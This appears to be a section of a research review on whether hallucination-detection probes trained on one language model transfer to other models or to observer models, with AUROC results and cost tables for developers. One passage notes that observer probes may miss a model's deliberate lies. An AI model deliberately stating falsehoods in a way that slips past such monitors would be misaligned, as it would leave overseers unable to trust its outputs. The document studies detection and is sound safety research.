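In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested conversion on models' own errors. They used six models that answer questions about images and labelled each word of the answers as hallucinated or not. They trained their probe, a small recurrent network, only on the labelled answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. To convert it for another model, they fed that model's answers to LLaVA as well, matched the two sets of activations word by word, and fitted a ridge regression from one to the other. This took about 13,000 unlabelled answers per model.

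| New model | AUROC, converted probe | AUROC, new probe | F1, converted probe | F1, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| InternVL2-4B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The converted probes ranked words almost as well as new probes did, but F1 fell noticeably for two of the models. The researchers kept the threshold they had chosen for LLaVA. LLaVA hallucinated 15.6% of the words in its test answers and GLM 6.4%, so that threshold probably flags too many words in a more accurate model.

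This test is easier than finding factual errors in ordinary text for two reasons. First, the evidence is in the image, so a model needs little outside knowledge to detect a wrong colour or count. Second, word-level scores include many easy cases, because words such as "the" are rarely wrong. A probe can therefore raise its AUROC by recognising which words give the answer.

*CHORD* tests a detector on text models. The detector is a network larger than an ordinary probe, and it uses distances and similarities between a model's activations at different layers and tokens because these vary less from one model to another than the activations themselves. After training on labelled answers from two model families, it had average AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83 on six Llama and Qwen models from families left out of its training. Semantic entropy scored 0.69 to 0.72 on the same answers. A detector for a model's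 own errors can therefore work on a new family without new labels, but this one needed labels from several other models, and ordinary probes failed completely in the same test.

### Can one model check another's text?

A probe can check another model's text without any matching of activations between models if the probe's original model processes the finished text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models, using that model's own long answers, and tested it on answers from the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text. They didn't repeat this test with linear probes, but CH-Wang and colleagues' earlier result with Llama-2 models also suggests that a probe can work on another model's text.

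*Grounding Probes* applies this method to answers that should follow a source. A separate "observer" model receives the source, the question and the answer, and a linear probe uses the observer's activations. One probe covers all six models that wrote the RAGTruth responses, including GPT-4. Leaving one model's responses out of the probe's training data lowered AUROC on that model's responses by about 0.02.

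A smaller observer works almost as well as a larger one, with an AUROC of 0.879 at 3 billion parameters and 0.894 at 14 billion. The probes also reached 0.86 to 0.88 within the business descriptions alone, so RAGTruth's mix of tasks doesn't explain these scores. Prompting the same observers to say whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave only 0.42 to 0.73, so the probes recovered information missing from the observers' replies.

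*Do transformers notice their own mistakes?* (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar results with Gemma-2 observers. Its linear probes reached an F1 of up to 0.99 on news summaries. On short stories that end in a contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the probe on the largest observer scored 0.84. Fine-tuning a Gemma-2-9B observer on correct stories raised its probe's score from 0.75 to 0.89. Simple methods based on word overlap do poorly on such stories because the wording contains few clues to the contradiction.

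In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors to find the token where a hallucination begins. Detectors trained on another model's activations matched or beat detectors trained on those of the model that wrote the text, in some cases even when the other model was smaller. The evidence is thin because one of the three test sets contains only 57 such tokens.

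Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model as a shared detector. On answers from Qwen3.5-4B, which supplied none of the training labels, the detector had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the converted probe. However, it requires running a model several times larger than the one it checks.

### Does the writer have private knowledge of its errors?

Probes on a model's own activations are appealing partly because they might detect something that can't be seen from outside the model, such as a trace of it having guessed. If this were the main signal, a probe that reads another model's activations should work much worse. Obeso and colleagues found small losses, which suggests that most of what their probes detect is also present in a different model's activations when it processes the same text.

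Probes may still detect more than clues in the wording. Language models learn from much the same public text, so a person who is obscure to one model is probably obscure to another. A probe on an observer model could flag a birth date that another model invented because the observer's activations also reflect that the person is unfamiliar. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and that text from smaller models was easier to check. Both findings fit the idea that a probe depends on what the observer has learned, although the larger models also had more adapter parameters to train.

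The labels may make this kind of transfer look better than it is. If the web-search labels wrongly flag obscure entities, they do so for all five models, and a probe on any observer that represents obscurity could predict those mistakes. On RAGTruth and the image questions, the input contains the evidence needed to judge an answer, so the writer has little chance of an advantage over an observer.

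A better test would use subjects on which only one of the two models is reliable. If a probe on the writer's activations caught errors that the observer missed, even on subjects where the observer was more reliable, the writer's activations would have to contain information that the observer's lack. An observer should also do poorly on deliberate lies. It might detect that a statement is false, but the text doesn't show whether the writer had the right answer available.

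### What to do when the model is updated

Whichever method a developer chooses, they need to label some of the new model's answers, because the old model's threshold may not suit the new one. The number of labels depends on the precision required. If the developer uses 100 correct answers to set a 10% false positive rate, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. With 400, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. Measuring recall takes more labelling if the new model is rarely wrong. At a 5% error rate, the developer would have to label about 2,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

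| Option | Further labels | Computation | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old weights | None | Almost none | The new model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of the old one |
| Convert the weights | None | 600 unlabelled sentences through both models | The old labelled text is gone or private |
| Retrain on the old labelled text | None | One forward pass per text, then a quick fit | The old labelled text is available |
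| Label new answers and retrain | Thousands | Generating and checking the answers | The new model makes different kinds of error |
| Keep an observer model | None | An extra forward pass for every answer | The new model's activations are unavailable |

Retraining on old labelled text is often the best choice after direct reuse. The new model processes text that the old one wrote, and the labels stay the same. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and it came within 0.02 AUROC of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. They have released their labelled answers so that others can do this. Retraining also takes little compute. In *Grounding Probes*, processing about 15,000 responses and fitting a probe took 14 to 50 minutes on one GPU. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining over conversion whenever the original text is available.

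Labelling new long answers costs far more because, at 13 entities per answer, even 2,000 answers contain about 26,000 entities to check by web search. The expense is easiest to justify if a test on a few hundred labelled answers shows that a probe trained on old text misses many of the new model's errors.

An observer needs no new training, but it adds computation for as long as the system runs. Processing one RAGTruth response took 60 milliseconds on average with the 3-billion-parameter observer and 198 with the largest. That is fast enough for checking finished answers. To stop an answer midway, the observer would have to process each token as quickly as the other model generates it.

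The most obvious missing experiment is to train a hallucination probe on one model, apply it unchanged to a chat or distilled successor, and score it on that successor's own factual errors. Tsatsos tested only harmful requests, and Choi and colleagues trained new probes for each model. Rotation also needs testing on text models' own factual errors, since the results so far come from prepared answers and other kinds of task.

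The evidence also doesn't cover heavy reinforcement learning. Tsatsos left out successors trained only with reinforcement learning because the available ones had activations almost identical to the base model's (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). Much longer training could change a model far more.

None of these studies ran a probe on the activations of a closed frontier model, which only the model's developer can do. Alpman and Altun's results cover only models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Outsiders can still use an open model as an observer, but the closed models in RAGTruth date from 2023. Newer ones may make errors about subjects that no open observer has learned well, and Obeso and colleagues already found text from stronger models harder to check.
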